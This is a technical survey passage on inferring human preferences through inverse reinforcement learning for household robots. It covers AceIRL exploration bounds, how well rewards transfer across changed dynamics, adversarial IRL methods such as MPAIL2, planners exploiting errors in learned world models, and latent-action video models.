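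*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the rate at which loss shrinks for a learner that can choose the dynamics under which the expert acts. Across the available dynamics, the loss after n demonstrations is roughly proportional to 1/n, however many dynamics there are. For dynamics outside that set, the loss shrinks at the same rate, but only down to a fixed bias that more demonstrations can't remove. A robot that had only watched people near steady tables could have such a bias about wobbly ones.

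## Choosing what to explore and where to watch the person

A robot can reduce its model error by gathering more transitions, but it can't try every action in every state of a flat. So it has to choose where to go and, if the person will answer questions, where to ask them.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent explores to find actions that bring more reward. It receives a reward after each step, so it can drop actions that turn out to be poor. A robot inferring preferences receives no rewards. It learns only where its action led and perhaps what the person would have done in its place.

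Much of that information wouldn't change the robot's plans. Suppose the robot estimates that clearing the table first is worth between 6 and 8 to the person, vacuuming first between 5 and 7, and sorting the cellar first between 0 and 3. It is most uncertain about the cellar, but even at 3, sorting the cellar first would be worth less than either alternative. The robot should explore the table and the floor, where a better estimate could change which plan looks best.

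### How AceIRL explores

AceIRL, the exploration algorithm of Lindner and colleagues, applies this idea to a world with unknown dynamics. The robot acts in episodes of H steps that all begin in the same state. In each state the robot reaches, the person gives the action they would take there. The robot counts the transitions and answers to estimate the dynamics, P̂, and the person's policy, π̂. The aim is for a plan made in the learned model with a recovered reward to lose at most ε in the real world, with probability at least 1 − δ.

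The first calculation puts a confidence interval on the reward at each state, action and step. It combines the error bound from the previous section with the number of visits n:

C_h(s,a) = (H − h) R_max × min(1, 2√(2ℓ/n)), where ℓ = ln(24SAHn²/δ)

R_max is the highest possible reward for one step, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The interval starts at the highest total reward possible over the remaining steps and eventually shrinks roughly as 1/√n, as errors in averages do.

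The second calculation carries this uncertainty back to earlier states:

E_h(s,a) = min((H − h) R_max, C_h(s,a) + Σ_s' P̂(s'|s,a) max_a' E_{h+1}(s',a'))

This is a Bellman equation with uncertainty in place of reward. A poorly known state adds to the uncertainty of every action that might lead there, in proportion to the chance of reaching it. A state that the robot is very unlikely to reach therefore adds little.

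A simple version, AceIRL Greedy, always steers the robot toward the largest E. The full algorithm makes two changes. First, it chooses the exploration policy predicted to leave the least uncertainty. Before the robot runs N_E episodes, the algorithm uses P̂ to predict how often each candidate policy will visit each state and action, adds those visits to n, and computes the intervals that would result.

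The other change limits exploration to policies that could plausibly be optimal. After each round, the robot infers a reward from all its data and computes the best policy for that reward in the learned model. It keeps every policy whose value is within 10ε_k of the best policy's value, where ε_k is the current uncertainty about values. At first ε_k is so large that the robot keeps every policy. As ε_k falls, the robot discards policies such as sorting the cellar first, and no longer explores to evaluate them. It stops exploring entirely when four times the remaining uncertainty at the starting state is at most ε.

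### How many samples it needs

Lindner and colleagues prove that the number of samples is at most of the order of

H⁵ R_max² S A / ε²

leaving out constants and logarithms. The factor SA is there because the robot may have to learn about every action in every state. Halving the permitted loss ε takes four times as many samples, since the intervals shrink as 1/√n. R_max only sets the scale, so doubling both R_max and ε changes nothing.

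The number of visits needed depends on the horizon H in three ways. An error in P̂ can misplace up to H steps' worth of reward, and such errors can add up over H steps, so the total error is about H² R_max/√n. Keeping it below ε takes about H⁴R_max²/ε² visits. A further factor of H comes from allowing the reward to differ from step to step, and is not needed if the reward stays the same.

A second bound is meant to be better when the best action in each state is clearly better than the next best. But as printed, it divides by the smallest gap over all actions, including the best action, whose gap is zero. The formula therefore never improves on the first bound, so the evidence for the full algorithm comes from the experiments.

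### Why greedy exploration lost to random exploration

In the main test, Four Paths, four corridors of ten states each lead away from a central state. Moves in each corridor fail with their own probability, up to 30%, and send the robot the opposite way. The end of one corridor has a reward of 1. Double Chain is a single row of 31 states with the reward at one end and the robot starting in the middle. The table gives the average number of samples before the robot's policy came within 0.4 of the best, on a scale where the worst possible policy scores 1:

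| Method | Four Paths, 50 episodes per round | Four Paths, 200 per round | Double Chain, 50 per round | Double Chain, 200 per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceIRL | 10,780 | 16,160 | 11,580 | 20,400 |
| AceIRL Greedy | 24,180 | 52,000 | 16,240 | 37,200 |
| Random exploration | 17,840 | 17,840 | 23,640 | 23,640 |
| Uniform sampling of any state | 1,900 | 1,900 | 1,980 | 1,980 |

The greedy version commits to one target for a whole round. Suppose the robot has visited each of four corridors 10 times and has 40 more visits to make. If it spends all 40 on one corridor, the uncertainty there falls by more than half, but the largest uncertainty stays the same because the other three corridors got no new visits. Making 10 more visits to each corridor would cut the largest uncertainty by 29%. Random exploration at least spreads its visits. The results fit this explanation, since the greedy version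 did much worse with longer rounds, and on Double Chain it beat random exploration with short rounds but not with long ones. The greedy version also spends time on corridors that are no longer plausible choices.

In three smaller environments, with one episode per round, AceIRL had little or no advantage over random exploration. For example, both needed about 20 samples in randomly generated worlds with nine states.

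Uniform sampling needed far fewer samples because it used a simulator that could be set to any state. Without one, a robot has to walk ten steps to learn anything about the end of a corridor. The theoretical bounds for the two methods are of the same order, but in Four Paths the robot without the simulator needed nearly six times as many samples.

These figures count the samples taken until the policy was good, judged by the true reward. The robot could not have known that the policy was good from the stopping rule, which requires the total uncertainty to fall to a quarter of ε. On Four Paths, 10,780 samples are about 540 episodes, and with δ = 0.1 the interval for the first action would still be at least 12 out of a possible 20.

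AceIRL only works when there are few enough states to count visits to each one, and it returns to the same starting state after every episode. A flat doesn't reset between episodes, and exploring it can do permanent damage. The algorithm also depends on a person who will answer in any state the robot reaches, so it doesn't cover inference from a single observed state. In that case, the evidence about the person is fixed before the robot arrives, and exploring can only improve the model of the dynamics that the robot uses to interpret that evidence.

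### Is inferring a reward harder than ordinary reinforcement learning?

Lindner and colleagues left open whether IRL inherently needs more data than learning to earn a known reward. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, gave a partial answer. They first criticised AceIRL's measure of success, which they say doesn't properly account for the learned dynamics. They constructed pairs of problems whose distance is 0 by that measure although their sets of rewards are far apart. By their reading of the proof, AceIRL's sample bound also needs another factor of S, because the intervals must hold for every value function V at once.

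Their own measure uses the formula for feasible rewards, which gives a reward from values V, penalties A and the dynamics. For each V and A, they compute one reward with the true dynamics and one with the learner's estimates, then take the largest average difference in value under any policy.

Their online algorithm first explores without any reward in mind, to find a policy that covers the world well. It gathers data with that policy and then infers rewards cautiously, subtracting a margin so that the estimate r̂ is very unlikely to exceed the true reward r anywhere. This prevents a planner from chasing rewards that are only estimation errors. If π* is the best policy for r, π̂ is the best for r̂, and r̂ undervalues π* by at most ε, then

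value of π̂ under r ≥ value of π̂ under r̂ ≥ value of π* under r̂ ≥ value of π* under r − ε

The first step holds because r̂ is never higher than r, and the second because π̂ is the best policy for r̂. Like other built-in caution, the margin has the drawback of making unfamiliar places look as though the person dislikes them.

The algorithm needs about H⁴S²A/ε² episodes in the worst case. Zhao and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least about H³SA × min(S,A)/ε². Ignoring powers of H and logarithms, the two bounds match when there are no more states than actions. Most worlds have many more states than actions, so the upper bound is larger by a factor of about S/A. The proof of the upper bound also requires ε below H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is about 10⁻²⁵ for a world the size of Four Paths.

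They conclude that IRL is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. It needs at most about S times as many samples, where S is the number of states, because it must recover every reward that fits instead of a good policy for one. That is reassuring for a small gridworld, but not for a flat, which has far too many states.

The same paper has two results that suit a household better. In the first, the person only has to say whether the robot's action is one they might have taken, rather than name an action. In the second, the robot only has recordings of the person, and about H³S²/ε² of them are enough to learn a reward that is accurate along the person's usual paths. That reward may still be wrong about things away from those paths, such as a vase the person always avoids.

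### When the dynamics change

All these guarantees apply to the world in which the robot learned, but the robot will need to keep using the reward after someone buys a new table or polishes the floor.

Skalse and Abate prove that even perfect knowledge of the old world can't guarantee that an inferred reward will rank policies correctly in a new one. In their theorem about misspecified dynamics, the learner had the wrong P while inferring the reward. Here the learner knows both P and the person's policy exactly, and the dynamics change afterwards. Whatever the person's behaviour was, and however small the change, the rewards that fit that behaviour include some that rank policies in nearly or exactly opposite orders under the new dynamics. This holds even if the change affects only one action in one state.

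The cause is again redistribution across next states, which can be arbitrarily large. For example, a reward of 9 if a vase falls and −1 if it stays up averages zero at the old table, where the vase falls 10% of the time, but 0.2 at a slightly less steady table, where it falls 12% of the time. A learner could add or subtract 1,000 times this reward without changing any prediction about the old table. Squeezing past the less steady table would then be worth 200 more or 200 less, which would far outweigh the person's actual preference.

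A change in patience has the same effect. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, and a learner adds 90 to the reward for entering the hall and subtracts 100 from the reward for leaving it one step later. The two changes cancel, because 0.9 × 100 is 90. With a discount factor of 0.95, they lower the total discounted reward for going through the hall by 5.

The same warning applies when a learner revises its model, even if nothing in the flat has moved. AceIRL addresses this by inferring the reward again from all its data in every round.

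*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a more hopeful result. It assumes that the person's choices are somewhat random, as in the Boltzmann model, and that rewards are limited in size and depend only on the state and the action. If the learner's reward explains the behaviour almost perfectly in one world, the loss in another is at most proportional to D² sin²θ. D is the largest distance between two permitted rewards, and θ is an angle that is small when the two sets of dynamics are similar, so small changes in the dynamics cause small losses. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem because the size limit rules out adding 1,000 times anything to the reward, and because the loss can be small even when the ranking of policies has changed completely.

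### Watching under different dynamics

A learner can infer a person's reward more precisely by watching the same person under two sets of dynamics, P₀ and P₁. With P₀ alone, it can't detect an error in the inferred reward that amounts to potential shaping under P₀. With both, an error goes undetected only if it amounts to potential shaping under both P₀ and P₁, possibly with a different potential for each. If constants are the only such errors, the learner can determine the reward up to a constant and use it under any dynamics.

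That condition is enough when the learner has the person's exact policies, but not when it has to estimate them from recordings. The same 2024 paper gives an example with two states and two actions, in which the person wants to be in the second state. Their actions don't affect where they end up under P₀, and one action makes a tiny difference under P₁. The condition holds, but the opposite of the person's reward explains their behaviour perfectly under P₀ and almost perfectly under P₁. In a third world, where actions have large effects, a robot with this opposite reward would steer away from what the person wants.

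What matters is how different the two sets of dynamics are. We can picture the rewards that nearly fit the first set of recordings as a strip, and those that nearly fit the second as another strip. The true reward lies where they cross. If the strips cross at right angles, the overlap is small. If they are almost parallel, it is long and thin, and the inferred reward may lie far from the truth. Mathematically, the angle is the second "principal angle" between the two sets of undetectable errors. (The first is always zero, because constants belong to both sets.) If the inferred reward explains the person's behaviour to within ε̂ under both dynamics, the loss under any other dynamics is at most

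ε = ε̂ / [c × sin²(θ/2)]

where the constant c depends on the world and on how random the person's choices are. The bound is 66 times as large at an angle of 10 degrees as at 90 degrees. Even at 90 degrees it can be very loose. For the Boltzmann model with γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than the scale of the randomness, 1/c contains a factor of about 485 million.

The trend appeared in a windy gridworld, where one simulated expert faced a north wind and another an east wind. As these winds got stronger, the angle grew, and the inferred reward worked better when the wind came from the south, and when there was no wind but the robot's controls were rearranged.

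### Choosing the dynamics

If the learner can arrange where the person acts, it can choose the dynamics that reveal most. Consider again the person who gains 1 by reaching the door a step sooner, minds a broken vase by 4, and knocks it over with probability q if they take the short way. Suppose the learner already knows about the 1 and wants to find the 4. In the Boltzmann model, each choice carries information

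q² × p(1 − p)

about the penalty, where p is the probability that the person takes the short way. If the vase never breaks, the information is zero. It is 0.016 if the vase breaks a quarter of the time, 0.060 at 70% and 0.045 if it always breaks. A certain breakage is less informative than a likely one because the person then takes the short way so rarely that the learner sees little variation. The best vase to watch also depends on the penalty, which is what the learner is trying to find.

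*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* handles this circularity in two phases. In a warm-up, the learner watches the person under each available set of dynamics in turn, until its estimate of the weights θ is good enough to judge what is informative. After that, it picks the dynamics that would reveal most about the combinations of weights it knows least about. It infers θ again after each round.

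The guarantee described earlier, that the loss falls roughly as 1/n with n demonstrations, applies after the warm-up. The loss at a given n depends on how many independent features of the reward the dynamics can reveal. Cycling through the dynamics in turn has no such guarantee, because most turns may go to dynamics that reveal nothing new. The warm-up lengthens with the number of dynamics, and the learner can't compute how long it needs to be. The researchers set it to a third of the budget.

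They tested the method on random worlds with 20 states and sets of ten dynamics. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 new dynamics after 100 demonstrations. In the evenly diverse sets, every pair of dynamics differed about equally, while in the uneven sets some were near-duplicates and others were isolated:

| How the learner chose where to watch | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
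| Most informative, without a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Most informative, after a warm-up | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Earlier method by Buening and colleagues | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Each in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| One fixed choice | 0.182 | 0.244 |

In the evenly diverse sets, most of the benefit came from watching the person under more than one set of dynamics, and choosing among them added little. Choosing mattered when the dynamics were uneven. The version without a warm-up did best, although the proof doesn't cover it, which suggests the warm-up is longer than it needs to be.

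The difference was larger in a test with 100 mazes, each with three goals of different value. Without a warm-up, 20 demonstrations in mazes chosen by the method gave as good a result as 100 in mazes taken in turn. A person's behaviour can be informative even when they don't succeed at the task. The method often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal, and the simulated expert then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the ordinary squares.

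The experiments used small worlds, weighted sums of known features and simulated experts. The method also assumes the dynamics of each setting are known, whereas AceIRL learns the dynamics but observes the person in only one world. A robot with learned models could still estimate how much two rooms differ, because the 2024 paper on transferability shows that the error in the angle is at most proportional to the error in the models.

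Rearranging real rooms for a person to act in demands a lot of them, so in *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) the robot imagines changes instead, such as gravel in place of grass on a delivery route. The robot samples several reward functions it considers possible, plans a route for each in the imagined setting, and asks the person which of two routes they prefer. It searches for the setting and pair of routes from which it expects to learn the most. The dynamics matter less here than in IRL. They determine which routes the robot can propose, but the person judges the routes as shown, so the formula for their answer contains the two routes' rewards but not P.

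## World models learned during reward inference on robots

AceIRL counts visits to states, which is impractical for a robot arm that views a table through a camera, because it almost never receives exactly the same image twice. Researchers spent several years developing methods for such robots that need no explicit model of the dynamics. Recent work on real robots uses a model again, and the robot learns it at the same time as the reward.

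### Acting instead of modelling

The usual IRL procedure simulates the current policy with P and compares the result with the person's record. A learner without P can run the policy in the real world instead and record what happens. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), works this way. It trains two networks against each other. The discriminator, D(s,a), estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learner and not the person, and the policy tries to make that estimate as low as possible:

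min_π max_D E_learner[ln D(s,a)] + E_person[ln(1 − D(s,a))]

*Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a method in which the learner first runs its policy to collect trajectories. It then adjusts the classifier D to separate these from the person's trajectories, and improves the policy by reinforcement learning with ln D as the cost. The calculation does not include the dynamics P because it uses the real outcomes of the learner's actions instead.

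GAIL produces a policy but not a usable description of what the person wants. If the learner visits every state-action pair as often as the person does, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere. The learned reward is then the same for every state and action, so it contains no information about preferences. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) describes this as a deliberate tradeoff to avoid solving a new reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward.

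Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in 2018, tries to keep the reward. It fixes the form of the discriminator, so that the probability of a pair coming from the person is exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), and learns f. Once the policy matches the person's, this probability is one half, which means that f = ln π(a|s). That is the trivial estimator from Rawat and Rust again, with the old dynamics still mixed in. AIRL therefore splits f into a reward and a shaping term:

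f(s,a,s') = r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The potential Φ can then absorb the part that depends on the dynamics. Fu and colleagues prove that this recovers r, up to a constant, when the reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and the way the dynamics connect the states meets a further condition.

All these methods lack a world model, so they have to learn from real actions. GAIL and AIRL also use each batch of experience only briefly, because the policy that produced it soon changes. A successor called Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) stores old experience and reuses it, which reduces the number of real actions needed. Even so, *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier IRL methods could need thousands of runs. A robot in a flat could break something during any of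 them.

### How MPAIL2 works

Han and colleagues, at the University of Washington, built a system called MPAIL2 that learns a world model during adversarial IRL. The robot receives recordings of a task without the demonstrator's actions and without any rewards. It starts with untrained networks and has six components:

- The encoder compresses two small camera images and readings from the robot's joints and gripper into 512 numbers, z.
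- The latent dynamics predict the next z from the current z and an action. This is the forward model.
- The inferred reward, r(z,z'), scores a change from one compressed state to the next.
- The value, Q(z,a), estimates the total reward that will follow an action, including reward beyond the planner's horizon.
- The policy proposes sequences of seven actions.
- The planner samples 512 such sequences, 5% of them from the policy and the rest around its current best plan. It runs each one through the latent dynamics and adds up the predicted rewards and the value at the end. It then averages the best 64, giving more weight to higher scores, and repeats the search five times.

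The robot executes one action and plans again about ten times a second, so it plans less than a second ahead. The planner searches using model predictive path integral control (MPPI), a common method in robotics.

The encoder and the dynamics learn together by minimising

Σ_k ρ^k ‖ẑ_{t+k} − z_{t+k}‖²

Here ẑ_{t+k} is the state the model predicts k steps ahead, and z_{t+k} is the encoding of what the robot's sensors recorded. The factor ρ, set to 0.95, gives later steps slightly less weight. This loss uses only the robot's own experience, where every action is known.

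To train the reward, the robot maximises

average r over the demonstrations − average r over its own experience − a penalty

The penalty discourages the reward from changing too steeply between the two sets of data. The reward rises for state changes that are more common in the demonstrations than in the robot's experience, much as the feature weights did in earlier methods. The reward scores pairs of states, so the robot doesn't need a record of the demonstrator's actions.

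After each episode, the robot adds the new transitions to its store, updates all five networks, and re-encodes the original demonstrations as the encoder changes. This resembles the general loop of learning the dynamics while acting, except that the evidence is recordings of a task. MPAIL2 does nothing equivalent to simulating a past from a single observed state.

### The real-world runs

Han and colleagues carried out 96 training runs on two kinds of robot arm. An operator first recorded 10 demonstrations of each block task and 15 of putting a mug on a plate, by controlling the robot remotely. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs with 50 trials in total per task. "Best" is the most successful version of the networks saved during training, and "final" is the version at the end:

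| Task | MPAIL2, best | MPAIL2, final | Without planner, best | Without planner, final | Behaviour cloning, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a block | 100 | 62 | 64 | 34 | 94 |
| Picking up and placing a block | 82 | 68 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Putting a mug on a plate | 55 | 35 | 4 | 2 | 34 |
| Pushing, learned from video only | 63 | 59 | 29 | 26 | 26 |
| Pushing the opposite way, from scratch | 88 | 80 | 53 | 34 | 26 |
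| Pushing the opposite way, after the first task | 90 | 64 | 14 | 8 | 16 |
| Placing the opposite way, from scratch | 53 | 43 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Placing the opposite way, after the first task | 94 | 47 | 16 | 0 | 18 |

A version with neither a planner nor a world model, equivalent to DAC, scored 0 on every task. So did RLPD, a reinforcement learning method that also received rewards and the demonstrators' actions. Han and colleagues caution that RLPD might improve with more interaction, and that its earlier successes on real robots relied on pretrained image encoders.

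The version without a model scored zero on the real robots because it learned too slowly to achieve anything in a run of about 150 episodes. It did learn in simulation, where it reached 59% on pushing from images after 500 training iterations, while MPAIL2 had reached 78% after 100. AIRL, which can't reuse old experience, never exceeded 16% in simulation, so Han and colleagues did not try it on the real robots.

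Behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions, did well at pushing but poorly at picking up. When it missed the block, it often carried on with the rest of the movement with an empty gripper. MPAIL2 did the same in the first few minutes, but after about ten minutes it had learned to go back and retry the grasp. It could learn this from its own misses because an empty gripper moving across the table doesn't look like the demonstrations.

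The final scores are a better measure of how a robot would perform alone than the best scores are. Han and colleagues chose the best version afterwards, using success labels that the robot never received, and picking the highest of several noisy scores makes any method look better than it is. By final score, MPAIL2 did worse than behaviour cloning at pushing and about the same with the mug, but it was still far better at picking up the block, at 68% to 12%.

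Some of the decline may come from the planner. In simulated pushing, MPAIL2 succeeded 70% of the time with the planner after 200 iterations and 36% with the policy alone. After 500 iterations, it succeeded 34% of the time with the planner and 63% with the policy alone. Early on, the inferred reward changes quickly, and the planner can search for actions that suit the latest version before the policy has adapted to it. Once the reward settles, the policy catches up, but the planner's averaged plan drifts away from the best plan it has sampled. The inferred reward agreed with the true reward as closely as before, so the problem was in the planner's search.

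The transfer results suggest that MPAIL2 keeps what it learns about the world partly separate from what it learns about the task. A robot that had learned to push a block one way took 60 episodes (20 minutes) to reach its best performance at pushing it the other way, compared with 140 episodes (50 minutes) when trained from scratch. Transferring only the encoder and the dynamics worked about as well as transferring everything. Transfer mostly sped up learning, though, and the final version after transfer was worse at pushing than the one trained from scratch.

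### Measuring the model's errors

Han and colleagues checked the learned dynamics against 99 real pushing episodes recorded later than the model version they were testing. They compared the reward the model predicted with the reward the same network gave to the states that actually followed. One step ahead, the error was 7% of the reward's usual spread within an episode, and it rose to 43% at seven steps, the planner's horizon. Early in training, repeating the latest reward was more accurate than the model's predictions beyond one step.

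They also replaced the robot's real action with another that the planner might have chosen in the same state. The one-step error rose by only about 9%, so most of the model's accuracy did not depend on being given the real action. This may be partly because little changes in a tenth of a second, whatever the robot does. But inferring preferences requires information about what an action changed, and a model can predict well without containing much of it.

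The learned reward was also hard to check. Trained networks gave higher rewards to episodes in which the block ended nearer the goal. However, networks with random weights produced correlations between reward and final distance that were about as strong, though half the time in the wrong direction, because almost any function of the camera image changes when the block moves. Training reliably corrected the direction, but the strength of the correlation was not evidence that the reward tracked progress.

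A further experiment shows why the encoder is trained without the reward. Many world models for known rewards train their encoder to predict reward and value as well as future states, so that it retains whatever matters for the task. When Han and colleagues tried this in a simulated pushing task, the representation collapsed in four of five runs. The codes for the demonstrations shrank almost to a single point, and the reward network could no longer distinguish them from the robot's own experience. The average number of successes during training fell from 244 to 100.

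An inferred reward changes as the robot's behaviour changes, so it doesn't give the encoder the fixed target that a known reward would. Each change to the reward alters the codes that the dynamics, value and reward all depend on. The encoder can also always collapse to a single code for every state, because that makes the next state perfectly predictable. MPAIL2 avoids the problem by training the encoder and dynamics only on what the robot observed after its own actions, and its codes did not collapse on the real robot.

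### Success at a task is not agreement about preferences

Han and colleagues judged the inferred reward mainly by whether the robot completed the task, which doesn't establish that the reward matches what the demonstrator wanted. The training objective rewards resemblance to the recordings, without distinguishing things the person was protecting from things that merely stayed the same. A robot shown ten recordings with an intact vase in the background might learn to avoid breaking the vase, but it might equally learn to avoid a change in the curtains.

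Transfer to a new task doesn't settle the question either, because the robot received new demonstrations and kept its old dynamics, whereas the difficult case in earlier sections was to keep the old reward when the dynamics change. In a more relevant comparison, the researchers made the reward depend on the state and action instead of on the observed change, and the robot succeeded equally often. Late in training, though, the action-based reward ranked the robot's episodes no better than chance, while the outcome-based reward still had a correlation of 0.27 with their true return. Once the robot moved like the demonstrator, only the outcomes distinguished good episodes from bad ones.

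The demonstrations also came from the same robot. Even the "video-only" recordings showed its own arm under remote control, filmed by the same table camera it would use later, so it did not have to learn from a body unlike its own. The exploration was safe because the researchers confined the arm to a small workspace and put the objects back by hand, which would be impractical to do all day in a home.

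### Plans that work only in the model

As noted earlier, a planner can exploit the errors in a learned model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines this precisely. Let J_P(π) be the value of policy π under dynamics P. Two sets of dynamics, P and P̂, are exploitable if there are policies π and π' such that

J_P(π) > J_P(π') but J_P̂(π') > J_P̂(π)

In the earlier example of the vase near the door, the short way is worth 1 − 4q more than the long way, where q is the chance that the vase falls. If the true chance is 50%, the short way is worse by 1. But if the planner's model has this chance at 10%, the short way appears better by 0.6, and the planner will choose the wrong route.

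The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when a robot can choose from a large, continuous range of policies. The exceptions are models that already rank every policy correctly and models that give them all the same value. Restricting the robot to a short list of policies doesn't guarantee safety either. Planning over a short enough horizon does rule out exploitation beyond a small tolerance.

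Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens in three published world models. They mostly tested the cross-entropy method, a planner that samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples again around those, and repeats. On a task that requires going through a door in a wall, its plans succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. Some plans have a low predicted cost only because the model underestimates it, and a longer search finds more of these plans.

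In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The planners with this fault included MPPI, which MPAIL2 uses. The model's predictions hardly helped to identify the bad plans, because the endings it predicted for them looked as realistic as those for good plans. Limiting actions to the range in the training data removed only some of the failures.

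As a remedy, Tian and colleagues propose using an action-inference model to infer actions from the states the world model predicts. The planner adds a penalty when these differ from the actions in the plan. These world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five lead to the same place, so the check compares only their sums. It raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76% with hardly any extra computing time. Success was 61% when the planner instead penalised disagreement among five models. The check did not significantly improve planners that already had few such failures.

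MPAIL2 has some protection against errors in its learned model because it searches for only five rounds, looks seven steps ahead and then plans again. It also tests its plans on the robot. If the model wrongly predicts that the gripper will hold a block, the robot drops the block and the failure becomes training data for the next update. Learning while acting has this advantage only for mistakes that the robot can safely make.

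### Asking people what is realistic

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, suggest repairing a model without acting at all. They start from the observation that people easily recognise impossible events, such as an object passing through a wall, even if they couldn't demonstrate the task. Their method shows somebody two imagined sequences and asks which is more realistic. It gives each sequence σ a score, its log-probability under the learned dynamics:

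ℓ(σ) = Σ_t ln P̂(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)

and models the answer as

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ₂) − ℓ(σ₁)))

Training then adjusts the dynamics to make the recorded answers probable. It uses the usual formula for learning rewards from comparisons, but replaces the reward with the log-probability.

The wording of the question is crucial. Suppose one imagined robot reaches the end of a maze in three steps by going through a wall, and another takes seven steps along the corridors. A person who is asked which robot did better might choose the first, and a system that learned from this answer would reinforce the error of letting robots go through walls. The same person would choose the second if asked which is more realistic.

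The risk applies to earlier methods that infer preferences from imagined behaviour. For example, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) inferred the reward by asking users which of two simulated trajectories they preferred, in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*. This needed far fewer real actions than methods without a model, and one model could serve several users with different preferences. But some of the simulated events that users judge may be impossible in reality. A robot could ask about both plausibility and preference for each pair, using the first answer to correct the dynamics and the second to infer the reward.

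Comparisons carry little information each. In small puzzle worlds, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million of them to match or beat what a model learned from 1,000 real transitions. RENEW saves effort by starting from a pretrained model and asking mainly about places where an ensemble disagrees. The table shows the share of transitions in simulated mazes that each model predicted correctly, with 1,600 comparisons for the two repaired models:

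| Maze size | Before repair | Questions from random places | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, asking about random places made the pretrained model worse even after 100,000 comparisons, while RENEW improved it.

A program with access to the true dynamics, not a person, answered every question in these experiments, and it made no errors. The researchers measured the models' accuracy and uncertainty but not whether a planner exploited the models less. The method is better suited to ruling out obviously impossible events than to settling uncertain facts about particular objects. A vase that breaks when knocked and one that survives both look realistic, so a stranger's answers wouldn't tell the robot which kind was in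 the room.

### What pretrained world models could supply

A robot could start with a large world model instead of untrained networks. Such models learn from huge collections of video before they reach any home, and they could supply a prior over the dynamics. If the model assigned a 90% probability to a vase being fragile, then by the earlier calculation the vase's survival through five crossings would favour "careful" over "indifferent" by 6.2 to 1 before the robot had touched anything. Video of people also shows actions the robot can't perform, such as reaching a high shelf or filling a kettle.

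Most video has no record of actions, however. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) distinguishes passive models, which learn how observations usually change over time, from action-conditioned ones, which predict how the world responds to an action. A passive model learns a mixture of the two things that preference inference needs to separate:

p(s'|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) P(s'|s,a)

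Suppose that in one household, careful people step on the spot where a vase stands in 5% of crossings, and a step always breaks the vase. In another, indifferent people step there in half of crossings, but the vase is sturdier and a step breaks it one time in ten. The vase breaks in 5% of crossings in both households, so a model that predicts only what happens next is equally accurate in both, although the people and the vases differ. Breakages are also rare in video, as they are in demonstrations, because people are careful.

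V-JEPA 2, a video model from 2025, is an example of training in stages. It first learns to fill in hidden parts of videos, sometimes using frames from both before and after the gap. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) classes this stage as preparation for a transition model, not a complete world model. Predicting the effect of an action requires further training on data that includes actions.

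Another approach is to infer the missing actions. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes latent actions as a bridge between video that shows what changed and models that can be used for control. One network compresses the difference between two frames into a short code, and another predicts the second frame from the first and the code. Ideally, the code describes only what somebody did. *DreamDojo* (2026) uses such codes in place of action labels to pretrain a robot world model on human video, partly because the same code can represent an action performed by different bodies.

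The codes often contain more than the movement. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, prove for a simple linear version that the best code must include changes that nobody caused, because the second network has no other source of information about them. They also tested a larger model on pairs of videos in which different robots made the same movement. When they took the second frame from the other robot's video, the model predicted an image of that robot, because the code carried the appearance of the future frame as well as the movement.

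For preference inference, this is another version of the toy train problem. If a person lifts a cup while the train moves round its track, the code may describe both movements, and a learner that treats the code as the person's action would infer that the person chose to move the train. Even the intended definition of "action" can be too broad. *OnlyAct* (2026) tries to separate actions from the contents of the scene, but also counts camera movements as actions.

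Lee and colleagues show why several remedies help. An image encoder that responds less to the background leaves less irrelevant change to encode, and a small number of real action labels encourages the code to stay the same when the background differs. A robot's log can supply these labels. *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026) trains a controller that translates known actions into codes learned from varied video, and plans with it about as well as models trained on labelled actions. But the robot's labels describe its own arm, so they help less in separating a person's actions from a train's motion.

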